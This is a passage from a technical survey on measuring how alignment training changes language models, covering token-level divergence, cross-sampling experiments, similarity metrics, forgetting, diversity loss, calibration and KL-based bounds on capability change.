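The first two rows have similar values but measure different changes. Llama-2-7b was only pretrained, so its row covers everything that turned it into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, and their SFT still changed about as many tokens. The gap between SFT and GRPO cannot be attributed to the method alone, because the data and training settings also differed. The SFT runs used about 114,000 worked solutions, half of them from a separate mathematics collection, and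 a learning rate five times that of the GRPO runs, which used about 10,000 problems and a weak KL penalty.

The 0.2% figure may also understate GRPO's changes. Meng and colleagues checked the ranks at positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence was above 0.1. At around 30% of them, the trained model's top token was also the base model's, and at over 80% (DAPO) or 90% (SimpleRL) it was among the base model's top three. The rank method would therefore classify most of these strongly changed positions as unshifted or marginal. Reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability among continuations that were already likely under the base model. Even with DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%.

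### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions matter by having the base model and the trained model generate a response together, a method they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model generates the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them exceeds a threshold. The reverse version switches their roles. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B were between 0.03 and 0.1. After a set number of token replacements, the main model finishes the response alone.

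The table gives the share of tokens swapped when accuracy reached roughly the other model's level, with the average number per response in brackets. It leaves out swaps where both models chose the same token. Including them would make the numbers about 1.4 to 2 times as large.

| Test and training | Trained model's tokens put into base model's text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained model's text | Accuracy |
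|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.86% (38) | 8.2% to over 25% | 5% (29) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% to over 44% | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.53% (13) | 5.3% to over 14% | 4.73% (31) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.47% (230) | 5% to over 33% | 9.89% (181) | 32% to under 4.5% |

The mixture should perform like the trained model, since it copies that model wherever the two clearly disagree, but it does so with surprisingly little copying. The choice of positions also matters. When Meng and colleagues swapped tokens at random positions in the DAPO experiment on AIME 2024, accuracy rose slowly. With targeted swaps, even the first few made a measurable difference and accuracy changed steadily as the number grew, so the gain does not seem to come from any single token.

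On AIME 2025, the mixture scored just over 14%, compared with 12.7% for the SimpleRL model. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to less than half a problem.

The reverse swaps are the most relevant to alignment cost. Each one makes the response more like the base model's, and together they remove at least two thirds of the trained model's accuracy. The inserted tokens were mostly reasonable, and a reader might regard them as interchangeable with the originals, but they led to worse reasoning. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore change capability a lot. The experiment doesn't show whether equally few changes could destroy a skill that the base model already had, because the skill it tested came from the later training.

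Meng and colleagues also used divergence to guide training. When they gave extra weight to tokens whose distributions had just changed a lot, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight instead to the tokens that had changed least raised it to 44.9%. They interpret this as support for the importance of the divergent tokens, but the opposite weightings helped almost equally, so the support is weak, and the swaps are much better evidence.

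### What an average hides

Suppose a response has 500 tokens. At 490 of them the divergence between the two models is 0.001 nats, and at the other 10 it is 1 nat. The mean is

$$\frac{490\times 0.001+10\times 1}{500}\approx 0.021 \text{ nats}$$

A model that diverges by 0.021 nats at every position has the same mean and the same total, about 10.5 nats, as one that diverges by about one nat at ten positions and very little elsewhere. A divergence of 0.021 nats is roughly the effect of shifting an even choice between two tokens to 60 to 40. A divergence of one nat means, for example, that the changed model always writes a token to which the reference model gave a probability of only 37%. The even change therefore shifts every choice slightly, while the concentrated change leaves the text almost untouched except at ten positions, where it may determine which token is written. This matters little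 if those tokens are in greetings, but if they determine the method of a proof, the model may have become much better or much worse at mathematics.

Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, with a looser and a stricter limit on how far a token's probability could rise in one update. The stricter limit changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more. Either model could therefore have the lower mean divergence from the base model, depending on which effect was larger. They also followed the looser run through training, measuring each checkpoint on the final model's responses. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew faster than the lower ones, so any rise in the mean came mainly from a small group of positions.

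A useful report of drift therefore gives the mean along with percentiles high enough to capture rare, large changes. In the 500-token example, only 2% of positions changed, so the median and even the 95th percentile are 0.001 nats, but the 99th is 1 nat. The share of positions above a stated threshold would also show the change.

The number of changed tokens is worth reporting along with their share, because the same number of important changes can look minor as a percentage of a long response. On AIME 2024, recovering DAPO's accuracy took about twice the share of swapped tokens that SimpleRL needed, but more than seven times as many tokens, because DAPO's responses were longer.

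Finally, a report should give the positions that changed and the tokens that appear there, because percentiles don't distinguish a change at "Hello" from a change at "No". A shift in the first tokens can redirect the rest of the response, which is especially important for safety tuning, while a shift in a stock closing phrase usually can't.

### Following one model's answer

The position-by-position figures above, from Lin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, were all measured on text that the changed model wrote. At each position, the base model is given the changed model's answer so far, including any opening that the base model would hardly ever have written itself. A high rate of agreement therefore means that the base model would continue the answer in the same way when given that text.

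In the Llama comparison, 22.3% of the chat model's tokens are not the base model's first choice. If these disagreements were spread evenly, a base model that always took its own top token would diverge from the chat model's answer at about the fifth token. But they cluster at the start, so it would tend to diverge sooner. Even at GRPO's 95.1% agreement, the two answers would diverge at around the twentieth token.

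In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, the base and chat models' answers scored far apart. Llama-2-7b, prompted with only a plain template marking the question and the answer, scored 3.05 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety, while Llama-2-7b-chat scored 4.10 and 5.00. Yet 92.2% of the chat model's tokens were among the base model's top three choices.

Reverse KL uses the changed model's responses, but answers that model no longer gives appear only in the base model's responses, which forward KL uses. Jensen–Shannon divergence is more complicated because its values at each position do not add up to the divergence between whole responses. Meng and colleagues derive the exact sum, which uses text from both models and weights the two models at each position by how likely each was to have written the text so far. Once it is clear which model wrote the text, later positions add almost nothing.

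Cross-sampling partly avoids the problem because each swap changes the text that follows. But it still reduces the result to a score for the final answer. To see what else has changed, such as which answers have become rare and how similar the remaining ones are, researchers have to let each model write its own responses from the beginning.

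## Comparing sampled answers, and the loss of variety and calibration

When two models write their own answers, the texts soon diverge, and comparing them token by token no longer makes sense. Researchers compare the finished texts instead, which also works for pairs of models whose KL divergence they cannot compute. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult, because a similarity score may barely change when an edit ruins the answer and can drop close to zero after a harmless rewording.

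### What the text measures compare

| Measure | What it compares | Result | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of one to four words that two texts share, with a penalty for short texts | 0 to 1 | The same meaning in other words |
| ROUGE | Shared words, shared word pairs or the longest shared sequence | 0 to 1 | The same meaning in other words |
| BERTScore | Each token with its closest match in the other text, using vectors that a language model computes in context | Usually 0 to 1 | One wrong word among many right ones |
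| Embedding similarity | One vector for each whole text, by the cosine of the angle between them | −1 to 1 | Changed numbers, names and negations |
| MAUVE | Two large collections of texts, by how they spread over clusters of embeddings | 0 to 1 | Which prompts changed, and whether answers are true |

Suppose the reference model correctly tells a traveller, "The train leaves at 9:15 from platform 4", and the changed model writes 9:45 instead. Seven of the eight words match, so single-word ROUGE is 0.875, but the traveller would miss the train. "Departure is quarter past nine, platform four" is correct, yet it scores 0.13 because it shares only the word "platform" with the reference answer. Embedding similarity works far better on the paraphrase. It does worse on the wrong time, because both sentences are about the same train and one different digit barely changes the vector.

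*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested "aligners", small models that rewrite another model's response if it is harmful and should otherwise copy it unchanged. Two of the aligners did not explicitly label responses as harmful or safe, so the researchers counted a response as safe if its word-overlap score with the aligner's output was above 0.5. For one of the two, on a set of mostly harmless responses, this rule labelled nearly everything harmful and was right only 18% of the time. Low overlap showed that the aligner had changed the words, but not whether it had removed anything harmful.

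*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of how close machine-written text is to human text, which can also compare a changed model with its reference. To compare two collections of texts, a language model turns each text into a vector, and an algorithm sorts all the vectors into shared clusters. The proportion of each collection in each cluster gives two short lists of numbers. To avoid infinite KL divergences, MAUVE compares each list with mixtures of the two, at every mixing proportion. It plots the results as a curve and reports the area under it. An area of 1 means that the two lists are identical.

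For example, half of the reference model's answers might fall in a cluster of bulleted lists and half in a cluster of plain prose, while 90% of the changed model's answers are lists. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of proportions is then 0.102 nats, and MAUVE would detect this change easily. But the proportions could stay the same even if every fact in the changed model's answers were also wrong. MAUVE also needs a lot of text; Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per model and setting.

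The right measure depends on which changes matter. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, suggest BLEU where exact wording is important, as in translation, and BERTScore or embeddings where only meaning matters. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared automatic measures with human annotations of whether a set of answers differs in a way that matters for the task. The rank correlation was 0.67 for vocabulary measures, 0.81 for embeddings, and 0.93 for language-model judges that used a taxonomy of tasks.

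### Two samples from the same model also differ

An average similarity of 0.7 between the changed model's answers and the reference model's could indicate a large change or none at all. It depends on how similar the reference model's answers are to one another. Ghosh and colleagues call the average similarity between different samples from one model its self-alignment, and the average between samples from two models their cross-alignment. ("Alignment" here only means similarity.) They combine the two into a measure called separability:

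$$\delta_{A,B}=\max(\mathcal{A}_{A,A},\,\mathcal{A}_{B,B})-\mathcal{A}_{A,B}$$

By default they draw five samples per model for each prompt, at a temperature of 0.5, which gives 25 comparisons between the models.

In a smaller example, two models each name a good pet for a small flat three times. Two answers have similarity 1 if they name the same animal and 0 otherwise.

| Reference model | Changed model | Self-alignment (reference) | Self-alignment (changed) | Cross-alignment | Separability |
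|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, fish | cat, cat, cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| cat, cat, cat | fish, fish, fish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat, fish, dog | hamster, rabbit, parrot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only difference between the two models is that the changed model no longer suggests a fish. The reference model's answers agree with each other only a third of the time. Their cross-alignment with the changed model's answers is higher, at 0.67, so that figure does not mean that a third of the answers have changed. Separability would be the same if the two models were swapped, so it cannot distinguish a loss of variety from a gain.

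Separability is zero for the six different pets, although the models have no animal in common. The reference model never repeated itself in three tries, so three new animals are not surprising, and it would take more samples to tell whether the answers had changed. A score of zero is reasonable for Ghosh and colleagues' purpose, which was to find prompts on which people consistently prefer one model. When they showed raters five different pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, the raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. To measure drift, it is better to report the two self-alignments and the cross-alignment separately, with the same temperature and length limit for both models.

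### Right answers that become wrong

For questions with a known answer, a researcher can ignore the wording and check whether each model is right. But average accuracy doesn't show which answers changed. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after alignment. It may have kept the same 800, or lost 100 and gained 100 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that these are very different outcomes, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They count answers that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and answers that go from wrong to right as "backward transfer". The change in accuracy is the second count minus the first.

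In a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. If a model with accuracy a guesses evenly among k options whenever it does not know the answer, a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers are right by chance. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the later error rate to get the forgetting expected from luck alone:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

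If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and 10% of answers go from right to wrong, luck accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (Their own text gives about 6% for this example, which does not follow from the formula.)

The correction is probably too small, because it assumes that a model retaking the test does as well on the questions it guessed as on any others. On the same assumptions as before, an unchanged model that scores 80% knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. If it retakes the test with fresh guesses, 26.7% × ¼ × ¾, or 5%, of its answers go from right to wrong. The formula allows for only 1.3%, so the unchanged model would appear to have forgotten nearly 4%. As with text similarity, the remedy is to run the reference model twice and count the changes. Harmon and colleagues do recommend averaging over several runs.

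Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions, and called forgetting moderate when it affected 10% to 20% of answers. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the highest rates on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also produced substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Training a purely pretrained model to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Intellect-2 showed almost no forgetting and almost no gains, even in the mathematics it had been trained for, and they suspect that the training had hardly changed it.

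Some of this apparent forgetting has causes other than lost knowledge. OpenCodeReasoner, trained on a narrow set of programming data, appeared to forget a great deal, partly because it answered with a number where the test required a letter. The prompts also differed, with a few worked examples for purely pretrained models and only an instruction to reason step by step for instruction-tuned ones. So a right answer may become wrong because of the new prompt or format as well as the training.

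### Changes in default behaviour

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measure more than whether answers are correct. They sort 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do with ideal prompting. WILL covers what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and which requests it declines. HOW covers how reliably it follows formats, uses tools and keeps track of a conversation. Every result is a percentage change from the starting model. They trained seven instruction-tuned models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, using SFT or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

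After legal training, the multilingual scores of one of these models, Qwen 3 Next 80B, fell by 16.4%. Its scores on standard tests rose slightly, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions.

SFT changed the models much more than DPO did. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT sometimes reversed part of the loss. Compared with the starting models, Llama models covered 14.1% less of the relevant information in their answers after SFT, but 4.8% more after SFT followed by DPO. A second round of training can therefore restore something the first removed, which a measure of total training or of the number of changes would not predict.

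The averages combine very different changes. After SFT, Gemma models' answers became 39.3% less verbose, and their willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%. CapTrack counts both as forgetting, but a user who wants short answers would not consider the first a loss, and a model that declines to guess at missing information may well be behaving better. Thede and colleagues accept that not every change is harmful and that the harm sometimes depends on the application. Their figures are most useful when read one capability at a time, so that the reader can decide whether each change is a loss.

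### Fewer different answers

Alignment can also change how much a model's answers vary, which a test that samples only one answer per question cannot detect. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Two answers went into the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The purely pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the aligned version averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions for the aligned model and 1% for the base model.

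A common way to estimate whether a model knows something is to ask it several times and see whether the answers agree. If the model repeats itself whether it is right or wrong, agreement doesn't help identify errors. On questions where all ten answers matched, this method could do no better than chance because every question received the same agreement score. The uncertainty in the model's token probabilities still helped a little, scoring 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

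The size of the drop depends heavily on the set-up. Liu's main experiment stopped every answer after 40 tokens. With a limit of 200 tokens, on the first 50 questions, the aligned model averaged 8.30 clusters. Ten answers can form at most ten clusters, so the base model could lead by at most 1.7 at that length. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, but the result still suggests that most of the gap in the main experiment comes from its short token limit.

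The grouping method matters just as much. On the full set of 790 questions, the aligned model's answers formed a single cluster for 40% of questions when grouped by shared characters and 79% when grouped by embeddings. On the 200-question set, the share was 28.5% with shared characters and 6% to 9% with a classifier that checked whether the answers logically implied each other. One of Liu's robustness checks is also hard to understand. Raising the shared-character threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 should split answers into more clusters, but the reported share of single-cluster questions rises from 28% to 55%. The comparison between the two Qwen models is more trustworthy than any single percentage because both went through the same procedure.

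Other models changed much less:

| Model family | Pretrained only | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

The last stage for Tülu 3 also included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Liu blames DPO for the loss of variety, because questions with only one cluster of answers became more common after it. But measured by the average number of clusters, Zephyr lost as much variety during SFT as during DPO, and Tülu 3 lost variety during SFT and regained most of it afterwards.

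*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also finds that no single stage always causes the loss of variety. It follows two models, Think and Instruct, through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, and Instruct during DPO. A third model, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety. This fits the token-level finding that reinforcement learning changes fewer positions than SFT, but RL-Zero also had less training of other kinds. The trained models lost less variety in content than in form, as they still wrote stories that made logically distinct claims.

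### Randomness and originality

Some tasks call for unpredictability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four aligned versions of each. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, as people do. The base models also slightly favoured 7, but their answers were far closer to uniform.

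When asked for ten numbers in a row, most models spread their choices more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters three of the aligned versions were more uniform overall than the base model. The aligned models did this by avoiding repetition. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which happens by chance only about once in 650 sequences. The base models most often had three repeats, as a random process does.

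The models also played 500 games each of rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek. Their opponent could see the probability they gave each possible next move and always chose the best reply to the most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
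| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

An ordinary opponent cannot see these probabilities, so the table shows how exploitable the models are rather than how often they would lose in practice. The differences are still large, and the base model did better in both games at both sizes. West and Potts point out that the loss of unpredictability may be good for safety, since people mostly use unpredictable strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations.

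In their last experiment, people compared pairs of four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred on one, and the most pleasant on none. Overall preference correlated positively with pleasantness (0.34) and slightly negatively with originality (−0.08), which may explain why training on human preferences would produce agreeable but conventional verse. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each model had only five poems on each of the four topics.

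### Confidence without accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 40 are right, the error is 0.5.

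Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which they revised in 2026, measured seven pretrained models and their aligned versions on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy moved by three percentage points at most, in both directions, while calibration became much worse every time. Four of the seven pairs show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
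|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9%, 29.8% | 0.02, 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4%, 39.8% | 0.02, 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4%, 47.8% | 0.04, 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 43.1% | 0.06, 0.45 |

The cause was a rise in confidence. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 33.6%. Anyone who relied on these probabilities to decide when to check an answer would be much worse off with the aligned model.

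Hu and colleagues then moved the aligned models part of the way back towards their base models by merging, which means mixing the two sets of parameters. For Gemma-3-12B the results were:

| Weight of the aligned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval (instructions) | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
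| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The half-and-half merge beat both of its parents on MMLU-Pro and halved the calibration error, which Hu and colleagues present as a better model at almost no expense. Moving partway back towards the base model therefore helped on this test. But the same merge lost 30 points on following instructions, and its ToxiGen score, which measures how well a model avoids toxic output, was no better than the base model's. Even a 10% share of base parameters lowered that score by 28 points, while leaving mathematics and instruction following nearly intact. Hu and colleagues reply that a merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their own figures for Qwen2.5-7B do not quite support this, because every merge scored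 slightly below the base model on ToxiGen.

Others have had less success with merging. Harmon and colleagues found that adding even a small share of base parameters made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and severely degraded OpenThinker3-7B. Thede and colleagues found that merging reduced forgetting only by undoing some of what the model had gained from its legal training. These studies used specialized models and different measures, so they do not contradict Hu and colleagues' result, but they make it look less general.

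Fixing overconfidence may not require a return to the base model. Temperature scaling, which here means raising the model's temperature, lowers its confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. Hu and colleagues note that this requires a set of labelled answers for each task and cannot raise accuracy. But it does mean that poor calibration is partly a fault in how the model's outputs reflect what it has learned, which developers can correct separately.

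### When less variety is wanted

In many tasks people want the model to give the same answer every time. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats variety as the main failure in factual and reasoning tasks, since a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one accepted answer and any other answer is an error. A base model that says "Paris" in eight samples out of ten is more varied than an aligned model that always says it, but less accurate.

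As in the three-token example, measures of drift give the same figure for a helpful change and a harmful one. If the changed model always gives an answer that the reference model gave 60% of the time, the reverse KL is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Narrowing did little harm on school arithmetic. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Think model kept only 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K after SFT, but solved 92% of the problems. On harder geometry problems, it kept 54% and solved only half. It makes sense to protect variety only where the task needs it. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* reports a method that made answers more varied on tasks where sameness is unwanted and left them uniform on the rest.

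Liu's examples show how much the value of variety can differ even within one set of factual questions. Ten answers about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds all correctly said that the seeds pass through harmlessly, so more variety could only have made the answers worse. Answers about what Paul Revere shouted on his midnight ride were split between the popular "The British are coming!" and the more historical "The Regulars are coming out". This disagreement was useful because it gave readers a reason to check.

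## The mathematical link between divergence and capability loss

A given divergence can come from a helpful or harmful change, but it limits the size of either. If two models give similar probabilities to every response, their average scores on a test cannot be far apart. Several papers cite a short theorem to this effect to explain why a small divergence preserves capability. The theorem is correct, but it has strict conditions, and it does not prove that a method that stays closer to the base model loses less capability.

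### A ceiling on the change in a score

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, prove the theorem in support of a steering method that makes models rely less on gender stereotypes when they guess people's occupations. Write π for the reference model, π′ for the changed model and u for the score of a response. Then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]\right|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)}$$

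The left side is the change in the average score. The right side contains the reverse KL over whole responses and σ, which describes how widely scores vary under the reference model.

The proof starts from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any function g of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[g]\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{g}]$$

So the changed model can have a high average of g only if it has moved far from the reference model, or if the reference model already produced high values of g now and then. Now let g be η(u − E_π[u]), the score's distance from its old average times a positive number η. If the scores are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last term is at most σ²η²/2. Dividing by η gives

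$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\eta}+\frac{\sigma^{2}\eta}{2}$$

The inequality holds for every η, so the tightest bound comes from the η that minimizes the right side, which is √(2KL)/σ. At that value the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2KL). The same argument applied to −u bounds how far the score can fall.

Any score between 0 and 1 has a σ of at most 0.5, so the ceiling on its change is √(KL/2):

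| KL on the test | Largest possible change in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 5 points |
| 0.02 nats | 10 points |
| 0.08 nats | 20 points |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points |
| 2 nats | 100 points |

Halving the theorem's limit on how much a score can change requires reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value. At 2 nats or more, the theorem rules out no change, because a score from 0 to 100 cannot change by more than 100 points anyway.

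For scores between 0 and 1, the same ceiling follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2). *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives the inequality by sorting all responses into two groups, those that one model makes more likely and the rest. Sorting discards the differences within each group, so it cannot raise the KL, and calculus shows that for two groups the KL is at least twice the squared total variation. In the earlier three-token example, the reverse KL of 0.161 nats gives a ceiling of 28 points. Total variation is the same in either order, so the forward KL of 0.126 nats also gives a valid ceiling of 25 points. The actual total variation is 0.2, so no score can change by more than 20 points.

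### What the theorem requires

The proof compares the two models on the prompts of the capability test, so the KL must be measured on those prompts too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot KL on the occupation task, where it reaches 64, but test capability on MMMU and MMLU, broad sets of exam questions with and without images. Even if a KL of 64 did apply to those tests, it would put the ceiling at 566 points. They trained without a KL limit because bias kept falling as the divergence grew, and controlled capability by adjusting the steering strength instead.

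The theorem therefore has little to do with how well the steered models did. At full strength, Qwen2.5-7B VL's MMMU score fell from 46.0% to 37.7%, while Gemma-3-12B's went from 46.7% to 47.3%, a change within the margin of error. The text model Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.2 points on MMLU. Its accuracy on unambiguous pronoun questions rose from 88.5% to 99.7%, although it also answered "don't know" more than three times as often.

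*TMS* (2026), which uses a similar bound to explain forgetting, specifies that the KL divergence is measured on the evaluation prompts. *ThinkSafe* likewise notes that its analysis does not show that preservation on one set of prompts carries over to another.

*TMS* also applies the square root to each prompt before averaging, which can give a much tighter bound. In the earlier case of 100 prompts with 50 nats on one and zero on the rest, applying the bound to the average allows a change of 50 points. Applying it to each prompt and then averaging allows only one point, because the model's outputs on the other 99 prompts cannot change.

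The theorem also applies only to the average score of sampled responses, at the temperature used for the KL. In the earlier case of a 51% to 49% split that reverses, with a KL of 0.0008 nats, sampled accuracy falls by 2 points if the first answer is right and the second wrong, which is exactly the ceiling. But if the software always takes the most likely token, as it does in many benchmarks, the model goes from always getting this question right to always getting it wrong.

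Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem puts the same limit on gains in accuracy as on losses. In the earlier example, where the probability of one answer rises from 60% to 100%, that limit is 51 points. Accuracy rises by 40 points if that answer is correct, and falls by 40 points if it is wrong and the reference model's other answers were all correct.

The ceiling limits how much capability a method can lose but doesn't predict how much it will lose. If one method has a KL of 0.02 nats on a test and another has 0.08, their ceilings are 10 and 20 points. The first method could still lose 8 points while the second loses none, so ranking methods by KL may not match ranking them by capability loss. *CANS* (2026), which penalises drift on general prompts during steering, describes stable outputs as a proxy for capability rather than a direct guarantee of it.

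### Sharper limits that use the starting score

The bound also ignores how well the model did before the intervention. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, show that this makes it especially loose for scores near 0 or 1, which include the rates of rare failures. Best-of-n sampling has a simple exact limit for comparison. Suppose a share α of the reference model's responses have some fault. In the worst case, the reward model ranks every faulty response above every sound one, and the user then sees a faulty response unless all n samples are sound. The new rate is therefore at most

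$$1-(1-\alpha)^{n}$$

If 1% of responses contain an error, best-of-10 can raise the error rate to at most 9.6%. The KL divergence of best-of-10 is 1.40 nats, and at that divergence the general bound allows an error rate of 85%. Even at the starting error rate where best-of-10 can cause the largest change, the general bound on the change is 14 percentage points too high.

For other interventions, Kulynych and Asoodeh estimate such a limit from samples. They draw responses from the original model, calculate how much more or less likely the intervention makes each one, and sort them by that ratio. For a given starting rate, the worst possible score selects the responses whose probability grew most, so adding up the sorted ratios gives the limit for every possible score at once.

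One test of these limits used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored it by how often it complied with harmful requests. When the model was moved from one serving program to another, the limits stayed within about 5 points of the original rate on one benchmark. The limits were wide for versions with compressed weights. But on another benchmark, the 4-bit version's actual rate came close to the lower limit, so a change nearly as large as the worst case does sometimes happen.

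### Why long responses make the bound empty

This theorem's bound is weaker for longer responses because the KL adds up over the whole response, as it did in the earlier limit on differences in similarity between responses. At 0.05 nats per token, the theorem rules nothing out after 40 tokens. To keep the ceiling at 10 points over 200 tokens, the divergence has to average 0.0001 nats per token.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tiny rate for a reasoning response of 4,096 tokens. The total is 0.41 nats, which allows a change of 45 points. The paper itself bounds a related quantity, the error in the estimate of improvement that reinforcement learning relies on. The classical bound on that error grows with the square of the response length and reaches 1,677 in the paper's example, although the reward cannot exceed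 1. The paper's tightest replacement using KL alone still gives 8.2, even with a favourable assumption about the total divergence.

Li and colleagues also note that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence is concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The reverse KL is 0.082 nats, so the inequality limits any change in score to 20 points. But only 1% of the probability has moved, so no score can change by more than one point. KL could therefore overstate the risk from the sparse changes that reinforcement learning makes.

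Much of the divergence in a long response may not affect its score. A model that phrases every step of a calculation differently but reaches the same answers can diverge from its reference by many nats and still get the same score. Computing the KL over final answers instead of full responses removes this part of the divergence. But estimating how often each model reaches each answer usually requires sampling from both, and a researcher with those samples could score them directly. The general bound is therefore most useful for tests where the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

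### The Fisher approximation for small changes

KL is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative. It therefore starts out flat, and for a small change δ to a model's activations or weights, the first term that matters is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that determines how much the KL divergence grows when the parameters change slightly in a given direction. Forward and reverse KL agree to second order, and doubling a small change roughly quadruples both.

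The formula is easiest to understand at the model's output, where the model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Entesari and colleagues show that the KL divergence there is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains the same result for changes in log probability.

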